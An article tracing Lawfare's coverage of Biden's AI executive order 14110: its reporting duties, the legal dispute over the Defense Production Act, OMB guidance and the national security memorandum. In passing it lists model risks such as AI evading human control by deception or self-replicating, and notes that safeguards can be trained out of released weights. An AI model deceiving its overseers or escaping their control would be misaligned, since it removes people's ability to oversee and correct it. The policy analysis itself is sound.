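# Lawfare on Executive Order 14110, from Signing to Revocation (2023–2025)

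## The order and Lawfare's first coverage, October 2023 to January 2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023. The long order assigned work to most of the US federal government. Agencies had to write safety guidelines, study the effects of AI on workers and civil rights, hire specialists, and collect information from the companies training the largest models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

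Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, covered the order from its first week. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It covers a wide range of subjects. *The Week That Was* (Benjamin, 2023), a digest of one week's output, lists pieces on surveillance law, the war in Gaza, the criminal cases against Trump and the upheaval at the AI company OpenAI. Law professors, former government lawyers, think-tank fellows and students write for Lawfare under their own names and make their own arguments. Lawfare also carries podcasts that other people produce, and states that it "exercises no editorial control" over one of them, ChinaTalk. Lawfare itself therefore had no position on the order, though its writers and guests did.

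### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Its authority must come from the Constitution or an existing statute. It cannot create a statute or appropriate money, and a later president can revoke it. Biden issued an order because Congress had not agreed on a law. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, made that point and added that the work would fall on understaffed agencies.

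Most of the order therefore had no effect on private companies on the day Biden signed it. Morgan Lewis' *Biden Issues Sweeping Executive Order Presenting Opportunity and Risk for AI* (2023), a law firm's note of November 1, described it as "largely not self-effectuating", meaning that an agency first had to issue a rule or guidance. The order's reach was also limited within the government, because section 3(a) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) excludes independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set at some distance from the president, from the definition of "agency". In section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, Biden only "encouraged" these regulators to act.

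The order built on three earlier steps, none of them binding on companies. In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles. In January 2023 the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to test their models before release. The order required NIST to extend its framework to generative AI, Homeland Security to work the framework into guidelines for infrastructure operators, and some developers to report test results to the government.

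### The contents, as two students summarized them

Lawfare published its guide to the text on January 3, 2024, nine weeks after the signing. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarizes all thirteen sections in order, with almost no opinion. Danielle Dougall was then studying public administration at Columbia University, and James Ostrowski was studying law at the University of Washington.

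Section 1 states the order's purpose, and section 2 sets out eight principles: AI must be safe and secure; the United States should promote responsible innovation and competition; workers deserve support; AI policy must advance equity and civil rights; and the government must protect consumers, safeguard privacy and civil liberties, manage its own use of AI, and lead internationally. These principles guided agencies in carrying out the order but did not regulate anyone else.

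Section 4, on safety and security, is the longest. It begins by requiring NIST to write guidelines for "red-teaming", which section 3(d) defines as structured testing to find weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer taking part. The testers act as adversaries, looking for harmful outputs, unforeseen behavior and ways to misuse the system. The Energy Department had to build tools for judging whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Section 4.2 sets the reporting requirements for developers of the largest models and owners of large computing clusters. Section 4.3 calls for yearly risk assessments of AI in critical infrastructure and an advisory board of outside experts.

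The biological provisions in section 4.4 show how a president can reach private firms indirectly. Companies sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to order, and officials feared that AI would help someone design a dangerous sequence and buy it. The Biden administration had the White House science office draw up a framework for screening customers, and it told agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy from sellers that follow it. It did not order the sellers themselves to screen. The rest of section 4 deals with models whose weights are public, the labeling of AI-generated content, the security review of federal data, and a separate memorandum on national security.

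The later sections are broader and mostly softer:

- Section 5 aimed to attract foreign AI specialists through faster visa processing, to fund research, and to keep dominant firms from shutting out smaller ones.
- Sections 6 and 7 called for a report on AI's labor-market effects, principles for employers, and guidance against discrimination in criminal justice, public benefits, hiring and housing.
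- Sections 8 and 9 covered patients, passengers, students and other consumers, then privacy, including the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.
- Section 10 dealt with the government's own use of AI. Agencies were to appoint chief AI officers and follow minimum risk practices, and hiring rules were to loosen.
- Sections 11 and 12 set out work with other countries and created a White House AI Council to coordinate everything.
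- Section 13 contains the usual legal limits: the order depended on available funds and gave nobody a right to enforce in court.

The summary is a reliable guide to the order, except for one kind of error. Dougall and Ostrowski write that section 5.3 "instructs" the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power. The commission is an independent regulatory agency, so it falls outside the order's definition of an agency, and Biden only encouraged it to act.

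Dougall and Ostrowski leave out more important details when they define a "dual-use foundation model", the term that determines whether the reporting duty applies. Section 3(k) defines it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be one that "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The definition applies even if the developer has added safeguards. Dougall and Ostrowski mention neither this point nor the inclusion of easily modified models.

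The omission matters because a company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but someone who holds the model's weights can often train the refusal away. Weights are the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input, and anyone who has all of them can run and alter the model. The summary's wording might seem to exclude a model that refuses from the definition, but the order's wording does not. The possibility of removing safeguards is also why section 4.6 singles out models with public weights, on which Commerce had to consult and then report to the president.

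The summary also omits the interim thresholds that the Biden administration set to define "large" until Commerce issued its own definition. The general threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, and a lower one of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Dougall and Ostrowski name the two statutes behind section 4.2, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but do not ask whether the order was lawful.

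### ChinaTalk on the day after the signing

The ChinaTalk podcast had covered both the numbers and the legal doubts two months earlier. Its host, Jordan Schneider, a Lawfare contributor, talked to three analysts from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank: Vivek Chilukuri, who directed its technology program, and the fellows Bill Drexel and Tim Fist. CNAS's *ChinaTalk* (2023) is dated October 31.

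In *AI Executive Order*, the edited text of the conversation published by Schneider, Fist compared the main threshold of 10^26 operations with GPT-4, which he considered the most powerful model then on the market. He said GPT-4 had probably used about a fifth of that amount. If he was right, the duty probably applied to no model on sale at the time and was aimed at the next generation.

The four disagreed mildly about which part of the order was most valuable. Chilukuri liked the principles, most of which he saw as concerned with rights, privacy, civil liberties and safety. Fist thought that "most of the meat" was in the safety provisions. Drexel was most hopeful about talent, because agencies could hire AI experts directly and skip much of the usual procedure. He was more cautious about immigration, because so many of the instructions told departments to "consider" or "review" a change.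 Schneider asked why the White House could not simply tell the departments what to do. Chilukuri did not know, but from his experience with legislative drafting he suspected that Homeland Security had pleaded for flexibility and got it. He said that changes to work visas and green cards were a job for Congress.

The sharpest exchange was about enforcement. Fist imagined a red team discovering that a company's model could help someone carry out a new kind of large-scale biological attack. As far as he could tell, the government would receive a report but would have no power to stop the release, even of the weights. He had been a little more tentative the day before, when a statement from CNAS (2023) quoted him as finding it "unclear" whether existing powers would let the government block a release, though he expected the measures to push companies in a safer direction. Chilukuri understood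 the Defense Production Act as a power to make companies produce things. He knew of no administration that had used it to block production and was "a little surprised" to find it in the order. Fist saw one indirect way for regulators to hold up a release, by making the reporting requirements burdensome enough to delay it.

Schneider was the most skeptical. He described the government as "politely" requesting red-team results. That understates the order, under which Commerce "shall require" the reports. He made a stronger point when he asked what would happen if a company's testing or cybersecurity was bad, and said, "There's no enforcement mechanism here." Section 4.2 required companies only to hand over what they had, not to run a good test or pass one.

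Fist replied that the reports would supply the data for later action, and that measurement was all an executive order allowed. The first point is a fair defense, but the second goes too far, because a president's power to act by order depends on the statute he invokes. That August, as CSIS noted, Biden had used an executive order to limit US investment in Chinese AI with potential military and intelligence uses. The October order's weak enforcement came from its particular legal basis and from choices in its drafting.

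Drexel called biological weapons the preeminent AI safety challenge. He thought that the only advantage the models of 2023 gave an attacker over the internet was speed, and that they introduced mistakes. He worried more about specialized biological design tools, which might one day produce pathogens that could evade DNA screening. Fist nonetheless considered the screening scheme the most interesting of the biosecurity measures, because it acts on the materials an attacker would need.

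Chilukuri expected agencies to spend the next 540 days writing reports and updating standards. He thought congressional staff would read some of the reports, but he had low expectations of departments with little history in AI, such as Labor and Health and Human Services. Schneider doubted that anyone could settle what to do about open models in 270 days while capabilities were changing so fast. He was more hopeful about the chief AI officers, who might at least get visas processed faster. Chilukuri replied that the appointment would be nominal unless the officer had real authority and the right boss.

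### Too much regulation, or too little?

On November 2, Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues (2023) took up the opposite worry on *Rational Security*, Lawfare's discussion show. They asked whether the order was a responsible first step toward regulation or would put American AI development "in a regulatory cage". Alan Rozenshtein was a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer; he has since taken leave to work for the AI developer Anthropic. Lawfare editors Quinta Jurecic and Scott Anderson and its cyber fellow, Eugenia Lostri, joined him.

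Two of them soon made a general case for regulation in print, with Chinmayi Sharma, a fellow at the Strauss Center, a research center in Texas. After OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company rehired him, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society that wants to slow the rollout of AI must do so through "top-down government regulation". They drew partly on cybersecurity, where companies had long escaped accountability and found it unprofitable to slow down for secure design. A passage reproduced in the Strauss Center's *Chinmayi Sharma Discusses AI Self-Regulation* (2023) extends the lesson to AI, arguing that even well-meaning companies give in to the market when industry incentives and the public interest diverge. Anyone who accepts this argument should find the order too light,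 because its firmest demand on developers was for information and it left the decision to release a model with the company.

On the Cyberlaw Podcast, also on Lawfare's list that month, the host Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had the lawyer Jim Dempsey review the order. In his notes, which appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *You can't spell INFOSEC without the SEC*, Baker, by contrast with Schneider, calls the order "surprisingly regulatory" and predicts a flood of detailed rules and near-rules for the rest of Biden's term. Dempsey defended the accompanying draft guidance on agencies' own use of AI, which he expected to shape federal contracting significantly. Baker and Schneider disagree less than it appears, because Schneider was judging what the order could compel in October 2023, while Baker was judging what agencies might build on it.

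A different answer to the same problem was to work through technical standards. Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, mention the order only in passing, as one of several government efforts, but their argument bears on its international section. They wanted governments, including China's, to cooperate on AI assurance, the methods for checking that a system behaves as designed. They argued that rivals who guard their capabilities could still share testing methods, because publishing a method doesn't reveal how to build the system under test, and AI companies already publish them. They pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data under nuclear treaties while competing in arms, and proposed working through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which already has a committee on AI. Fist had sketched a similar path on ChinaTalk, with NIST's framework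 growing into ISO standards on which other countries could base their rules. The nuclear comparison is the weaker part of the case, because treaty partners could count missiles and measure explosions, whereas Wallin and Reddie concede that requirements such as "fairness" have no agreed mathematical definition to test against.

In Gluck, Wright and Patja (2023), a December 6 episode of *The Lawfare Podcast*, Matt Gluck, a Lawfare research fellow, interviewed Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the search company Elastic, about what the order meant for companies that rely on AI. They discussed whether smaller companies could keep up. The order offered these companies modest help. Dougall and Ostrowski list up to $2 million from an existing small-business fund, a pilot program of shared research resources, and support for smaller chip firms. The compute threshold probably helped them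 more, since it exempted nearly all companies from the reporting duty. Gluck and Wright also discussed whether companies would be able to dictate their own processes for complying. At first companies largely could, because until NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, section 4.2 required developers to report the results of whatever tests they had chosen to run on a list of dangers, from biological weapons to self-replication.

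## Company reporting, legal authority and agency deadlines in 2024

### What section 4.2 required

In section 4.2(a), the Biden administration gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports, including test results, from companies developing dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The reporting duty also covered anyone, including individuals, who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster.

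Developers had to report any current or planned training and how they protected it against tampering and intrusion. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they guarded those weights, and what they had done about dangers that red-teaming revealed. Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Both groups had to report "on an ongoing basis". The reports went to Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, handled them.

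The order defined dual-use models partly by their dangerous abilities, which nobody can measure before a model exists. The interim thresholds therefore used the amount of computation as a proxy, set at 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for biological models. The lower figure suits the specialized biological design tools that Drexel had worried about on ChinaTalk, since they need far less computing than a general chatbot. A computing cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

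Chips never sustain their theoretical maximum speed because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a company gets 40 percent of the maximum from a cluster exactly at the threshold, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It passes the biological threshold in about 42 minutes. A cluster a tenth as large would need most of a year to reach 10^26. Its owner would not have to report the cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger because better methods can produce the same ability with less of it. Biden told Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

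### Two statutes for two duties

The duty on developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute. Biden did not cite a specific section. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, identify section 705 as the likely source, partly because the order repeats its phrase "information, reports, or records". Section 705, in Title VII of the DPA, lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defense, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. This largely explains what had surprised Chilukuri on ChinaTalk. He had in mind the power to make companies produce things, which comes from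 Title I and which Biden did not need in order to collect information.

Biden used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), for the provisions on foreign customers of American cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. IEEPA applies to dealings with foreign persons after the president has declared a national emergency. Biden relied on the one President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. In his letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden cited IEEPA as the basis only for these provisions.

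Under the proposed regulations, a cloud provider would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person rented capacity to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a computing cluster that met a size threshold. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to check their customers' identities. Commerce could not impose these rules immediately because Biden had told it only to propose them, whereas he had told it to "require" the reports under the Defense Production Act.

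### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics focused on the DPA because it was the source of the burden on American developers. In February 2024, the attorneys general of twenty states objected that the Act allows the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology. A House subcommittee took up the argument at a hearing on March 21, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The chair, Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, asked what the reports had to do with defense production. She said the Act was for wars and emergencies, but the country was not at war and AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new power had no natural end. She also doubted that Commerce could keep the companies' secrets, since hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before.

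Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, made the most precise legal argument at the hearing. He said that the DPA exists to protect industry's ability to supply what defense needs, and that nothing threatened the supply of AI, in which the United States led the world. He also argued that reports would not increase that supply, and that a president could not use the DPA to act before Congress did, which then had 28 AI bills pending.

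Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focused on the separation of powers. She argued that even supporters of the policy should worry, because Congress seldom recovers a power once a president has claimed it, and a later president with other views may use it. She also inaccurately told the subcommittee that developers had to submit to red-teaming run by the government, when section 4.2 left the testing to the developers.

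The order's defenders at the hearing mostly pointed to inaction by Congress. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings said Biden had invoked the DPA because Congress had not acted. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress had passed only 31 laws that session, about half of them to name post offices. This explains why Biden acted, but inaction by Congress cannot give a president authority that the statute does not grant.

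Bullock and colleagues defend the legality of Biden's use of section 705. They argue that the section does not require an emergency and that, at most, the information must be relevant to "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They reject the distinction between production and safety, because testing is part of making any complex product. In 2018 BIS used section 705 to study the suppliers of the C-17 military aircraft, and more than ten pages of its report covered their physical and cyber security. Bullock and colleagues still find two features of Biden's use unusual. It collected this kind of data in peacetime, which President George H. W. Bush had objected to in 1992, and it imposed a continuing duty to report, whereas earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time.

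BIS gave its own justification in September 2024, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal ties each kind of information to military supply. BIS said makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so officials needed to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether the government should stimulate development. They also needed test results and security details, because the military cannot depend on a model that fails unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate. This answers Chilson's objection better than anything said at the hearing. The argument is somewhat strained on self-replication and biological weapons, where BIS argued that the defense industry must prepare for hostile use.

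The last major criticism came just before Biden left office, in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra concedes that section 705 could plausibly authorize the duty. But she objects that the information must serve the Act's purpose of securing defense supplies, while the order pursued vague social aims such as labeling AI content and preventing discrimination. However, the passages she quotes for those aims come from the order's opening sections. Section 4.2 has its own stated purpose, which is the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense.

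Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find powers of vast economic or political importance in unclear statutory language. The reporting burden is weak evidence of such importance, since BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined, but Mehra also cites delayed products and the political debate over AI. She accepts that President Trump could require disclosures of his own if he tied them to specific foreign threats, so she objects more to Biden's reasons than to the collection of information.

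Bullock and colleagues noted that nobody had sued by July 2024. A single survey looks safe from legal challenge under the wording of the statute. A permanent quarterly reporting duty was more open to challenge because it began to resemble the regulation that critics described.

### Rozenshtein's comparison with the Pentagon's threat

Lawfare appears to have published little on this dispute during 2024. Its most useful discussion of the DPA and AI came two years later, in Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against the AI developer Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein's article appeared the next day.

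Biden had used Title VII of the Act to ask for information. Rozenshtein inferred from news reports that Hegseth was threatening to use Title I, which contains two powers. The first lets the government go ahead of other customers for a product that a company already sells. Agencies use it regularly, and Rozenshtein considers it well established. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract, or allocate its goods and services on conditions that he sets. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have hardly tested it.

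Whether the second power would work against Anthropic depended on what Hegseth demanded. If he wanted Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, government lawyers could argue that the product was the same and only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favored the government. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, that would look much more like an order to make a new product, which the statute does not clearly allow. It would also raise the unsettled First Amendment question of whether training a model is a form of expression.

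Biden's order mattered here as a precedent. Rozenshtein writes that it "cuts both ways" for Anthropic, because after section 4.2 the company could hardly argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, but this did not make every demand lawful. He also points out that Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, and that a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. Huddleston had warned in 2024 that a later president might use such powers for other ends. The threat only partly confirms her warning, because Title I would have been available to Hegseth even if Biden had never asked a company for a report.

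### One survey and two unfinished rules

Commerce met the first deadline. On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out its survey. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies disclose their large models and safety tests, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The public learned almost nothing about the survey until September, when BIS called it "mandatory" in the proposed rule and a "pilot" in its press statement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies' answers were confidential under the DPA, so outsiders could not judge how useful they were.

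The cloud proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed on January 29. It combined Biden's instructions with an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Trump's order supplied the broader part. American providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and Commerce could restrict or ban accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, either for one person or for a whole country. Biden's order added the reports on training runs and the identity checks by resellers. The plan therefore let Commerce cut off access, which the reporting duty on American developers did not, but only for foreigners and only because of cyber threats.

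The idea of checking customers' identities had faced doubts since 2021, when Commerce first asked for comments on Trump's order. Some respondents said that skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Commerce offered exemptions to providers with good security programs. Its Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in a press statement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), that other industries already check their customers this way. Commerce took comments until April 29.

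BIS published the proposed rule for American developers in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024. Every quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had begun or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

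The proposal also raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data center, so it would have covered clusters spread over several sites. BIS left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Fist had said much the same about GPT-4 eleven months earlier.

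Neither proposal seems to have become final. AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the quarterly reporting requirement as a proposal in November 2024 (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024) and the rule for cloud providers as a proposal in March 2025 (AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, 2024). By then Trump had ordered a review of every action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

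### Deadlines and M-24-10

Agencies had many other tasks. Chilson counted 136 deliverables in the order, while GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, puts the number of requirements at over 100. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, more than one hundred in all. The tasks most relevant to safety, and to the government's own use of AI, roughly support the claim about timing:

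| Task | Deadline | What agencies delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports from developers and cluster owners | January 28, 2024 | BIS survey, January 26 |
| Propose rules on foreign training runs | January 28, 2024 | Cloud proposal, January 29 |
| Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI | March 28, 2024 | M-24-10, March 28 |
| Propose identity checks by foreign resellers | April 27, 2024 | Included in the January cloud proposal |
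| Set up a framework for screening DNA orders | April 27, 2024 | White House framework, April 29 |
| Write guidelines for testing dual-use models | July 26, 2024 | Public draft on misuse risks, July 26 |

The two late items missed their deadlines by a day or two, and both deadlines fell on a weekend. The national security memorandum also had a July 26 deadline, but only for sending a draft to the president, who signed the memorandum in October.

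The cloud proposal counted as complete although it never bound a provider, so completion does not show that a task had any effect. The testing guidelines, issued by the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, were still a draft open for comment. Developers therefore had no final federal guidance on managing misuse risks when BIS proposed to collect their test results every quarter.

M-24-10 had more force, because the White House can direct agencies without a new statute or rule. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the memorandum, "Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence". Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days, and most had to publish a yearly list of their uses of AI. The strictest rules covered AI that affected people's safety or rights. An agency had to assess such a system's likely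 impact and test it in realistic conditions before using it, then monitor it and train the staff who oversaw it. For AI that affected rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer them a human review where practicable.

An appendix lists uses that OMB presumed to fall under these rules, such as controlling electrical grids, screening job applicants and deciding who receives benefits. The Center for American Progress (2024), a liberal think tank, refers to the list repeatedly in its proposals for using existing presidential powers over AI. The rules' main weakness was that an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system, though the officer had to report the waiver to OMB. Without a waiver or an extension, agencies had until December 1, 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office,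 to comply or stop using the system.

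## The National Security Memorandum, October and November 2024

### Why defense and intelligence had separate rules

M-24-10 did not apply to AI in national security systems, which the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. Its safeguards relied on public lists of AI uses and notices to the people affected, and an intelligence agency often cannot provide either without exposing its work. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, recalled in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions, that the Blueprint had made a similar exception. Civil liberties groups disliked such exceptions, and when OMB issued M-24-10, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that its exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement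 "significantly undercut" its protections.

Biden had planned for the gap. Section 4.8 of the order gave White House national security officials 270 days to send him a proposed memorandum. According to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the memorandum was to guide the adoption of AI for national security and address how adversaries might use the technology.

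The 270-day deadline fell on July 26, 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), released that day, listed every 270-day task as complete. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the National Security Council had delivered the memorandum to the president. Biden issued it on October 24, ninety days later. He missed no deadline, because the 270-day limit applied only to the draft.

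### The memorandum, the framework and the annex

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25. It set policy and gave agencies dozens of tasks, most of them about "frontier" models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance). It formally remained in effect until Trump replaced it in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

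The rules for agencies' own use of AI are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covers every kind of AI in a national security system and is the direct counterpart of M-24-10. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that the White House kept it separate partly to make it easier to amend. A committee of deputies from the national security departments can change it without a new presidential signature. That suits a fast-moving technology, but it also means a later committee could easily loosen the rules.

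The memorandum also has a classified annex. The White House disclosed only that it deals with sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Aram Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school, understood that it concerned export controls, but he had not seen it. He told this to Lawfare fellow Kevin Frazier the day after the release, in an interview published on October 28 as *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja 2024).

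### Chips, energy, talent and theft

Lawfare's written guide followed on November 22. In *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) go through the memorandum section by section, much as Dougall and Ostrowski had done with the order. Janneke Parrish, known for her part in the #AppleToo workers' movement, was studying technology law in Amsterdam, and Megan Thomas was a law student at Georgetown. Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi was Google's head of policy for US civilian agencies, which Lawfare disclosed below the article. Google develops frontier models, so it had an interest in how the government would test and buy them, but the article contains very little opinion that this interest could have influenced.

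Much of the memorandum is industrial policy. The president's economic adviser had 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the AI industry's advantages, including chip design, electricity and skilled workers. The White House chief of staff had to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centers, clean power plants and transmission lines. Biden also declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the country lawfully.

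His power over all this was limited. CSIS read the word "coordinate" as a tacit admission that Congress, states and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and permits. Yet Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years, when the country's total generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts. On visas, officials had to meet within 90 days to "explore" ways of speeding up applications, the same kind of soft instruction that Drexel had noticed in the order itself.

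The White House wanted to keep rivals from copying American AI models, which would erode the country's lead. It used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful system, and gave model weights as the main example. Intelligence officials had to review whether their priorities adequately covered foreign threats to the AI industry, then list the weak points in its supply chain. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such information.

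Parrish and colleagues also mention "gray-zone methods", tactics that trigger no clear legal response. For example, a foreign government might require an American company to transfer technology or keep its data in that country. Section 4.2 of the order had only required developers to report how they guarded their weights. In the memorandum, Biden assigned part of the protection to counterintelligence agencies.

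### Voluntary testing through AISI

Biden also made the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the government's main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of unclassified testing before release. Within 180 days, AISI had to pursue such tests on at least two frontier models. Developers' participation was voluntary, and the White House made the two-model target "subject to private sector cooperation". A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum "a formal charter" for AISI and said that companies had already agreed to let it test new systems before release.

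Other agencies were to run the tests that needed secret information:

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI | National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Chemical and biological weapons | AISI | Energy Department pilot project, with advice from Homeland Security |
| Systems acting on their own | AISI | None assigned |

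Parrish and colleagues simplify this by describing Homeland Security as responsible for chemical and biological threats. In the official text, Homeland Security supplies expertise and helps interpret results, while the Energy Department provides the facilities. Those two departments and AISI had 210 days to draw up a joint plan for the classified tests, so this part was the least developed.

The Energy Department had to test models for nuclear risks both largely as they were and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more of their abilities. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model had covered easily modified models for the same reason.

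If AISI or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and recommend remedies, but it could not delay the release. Fist had complained about the same limit in the order a year earlier. Gavoor raised a legal doubt with Frazier about whether AISI was a regulatory agency that Congress had never authorized, at a time when courts were skeptical of such agencies. The limits on AISI's power answer that doubt. It was not a regulator, because it needed a company's consent to test a model and could only make recommendations afterward.

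Parrish and colleagues noticed that the White House had defined "AI safety" and "AI security" but not "AI trustworthiness". They concluded that agencies could decide what minimum standards their systems had to meet. The omission matters most in testing and procurement, where officials had to assess trustworthiness without an agreed definition. It matters less for agencies' riskiest uses of AI, because the framework lists minimum practices for those.

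### What the framework prohibited and required

The framework prohibits some uses of AI, so Parrish and colleagues understate it when they describe it as "high-level recommendations". Agencies may not use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, to make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or to track people based solely on their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, notes that agencies cannot obtain waivers from these prohibitions.

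The prohibitions are narrow. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center objected in Just Security to the word "solely", because an agency can usually name a second reason for watching a person. AI may also handle most of an immigration case as long as an official makes the final decision. For autonomous weapons, the framework defers to an existing Pentagon directive.

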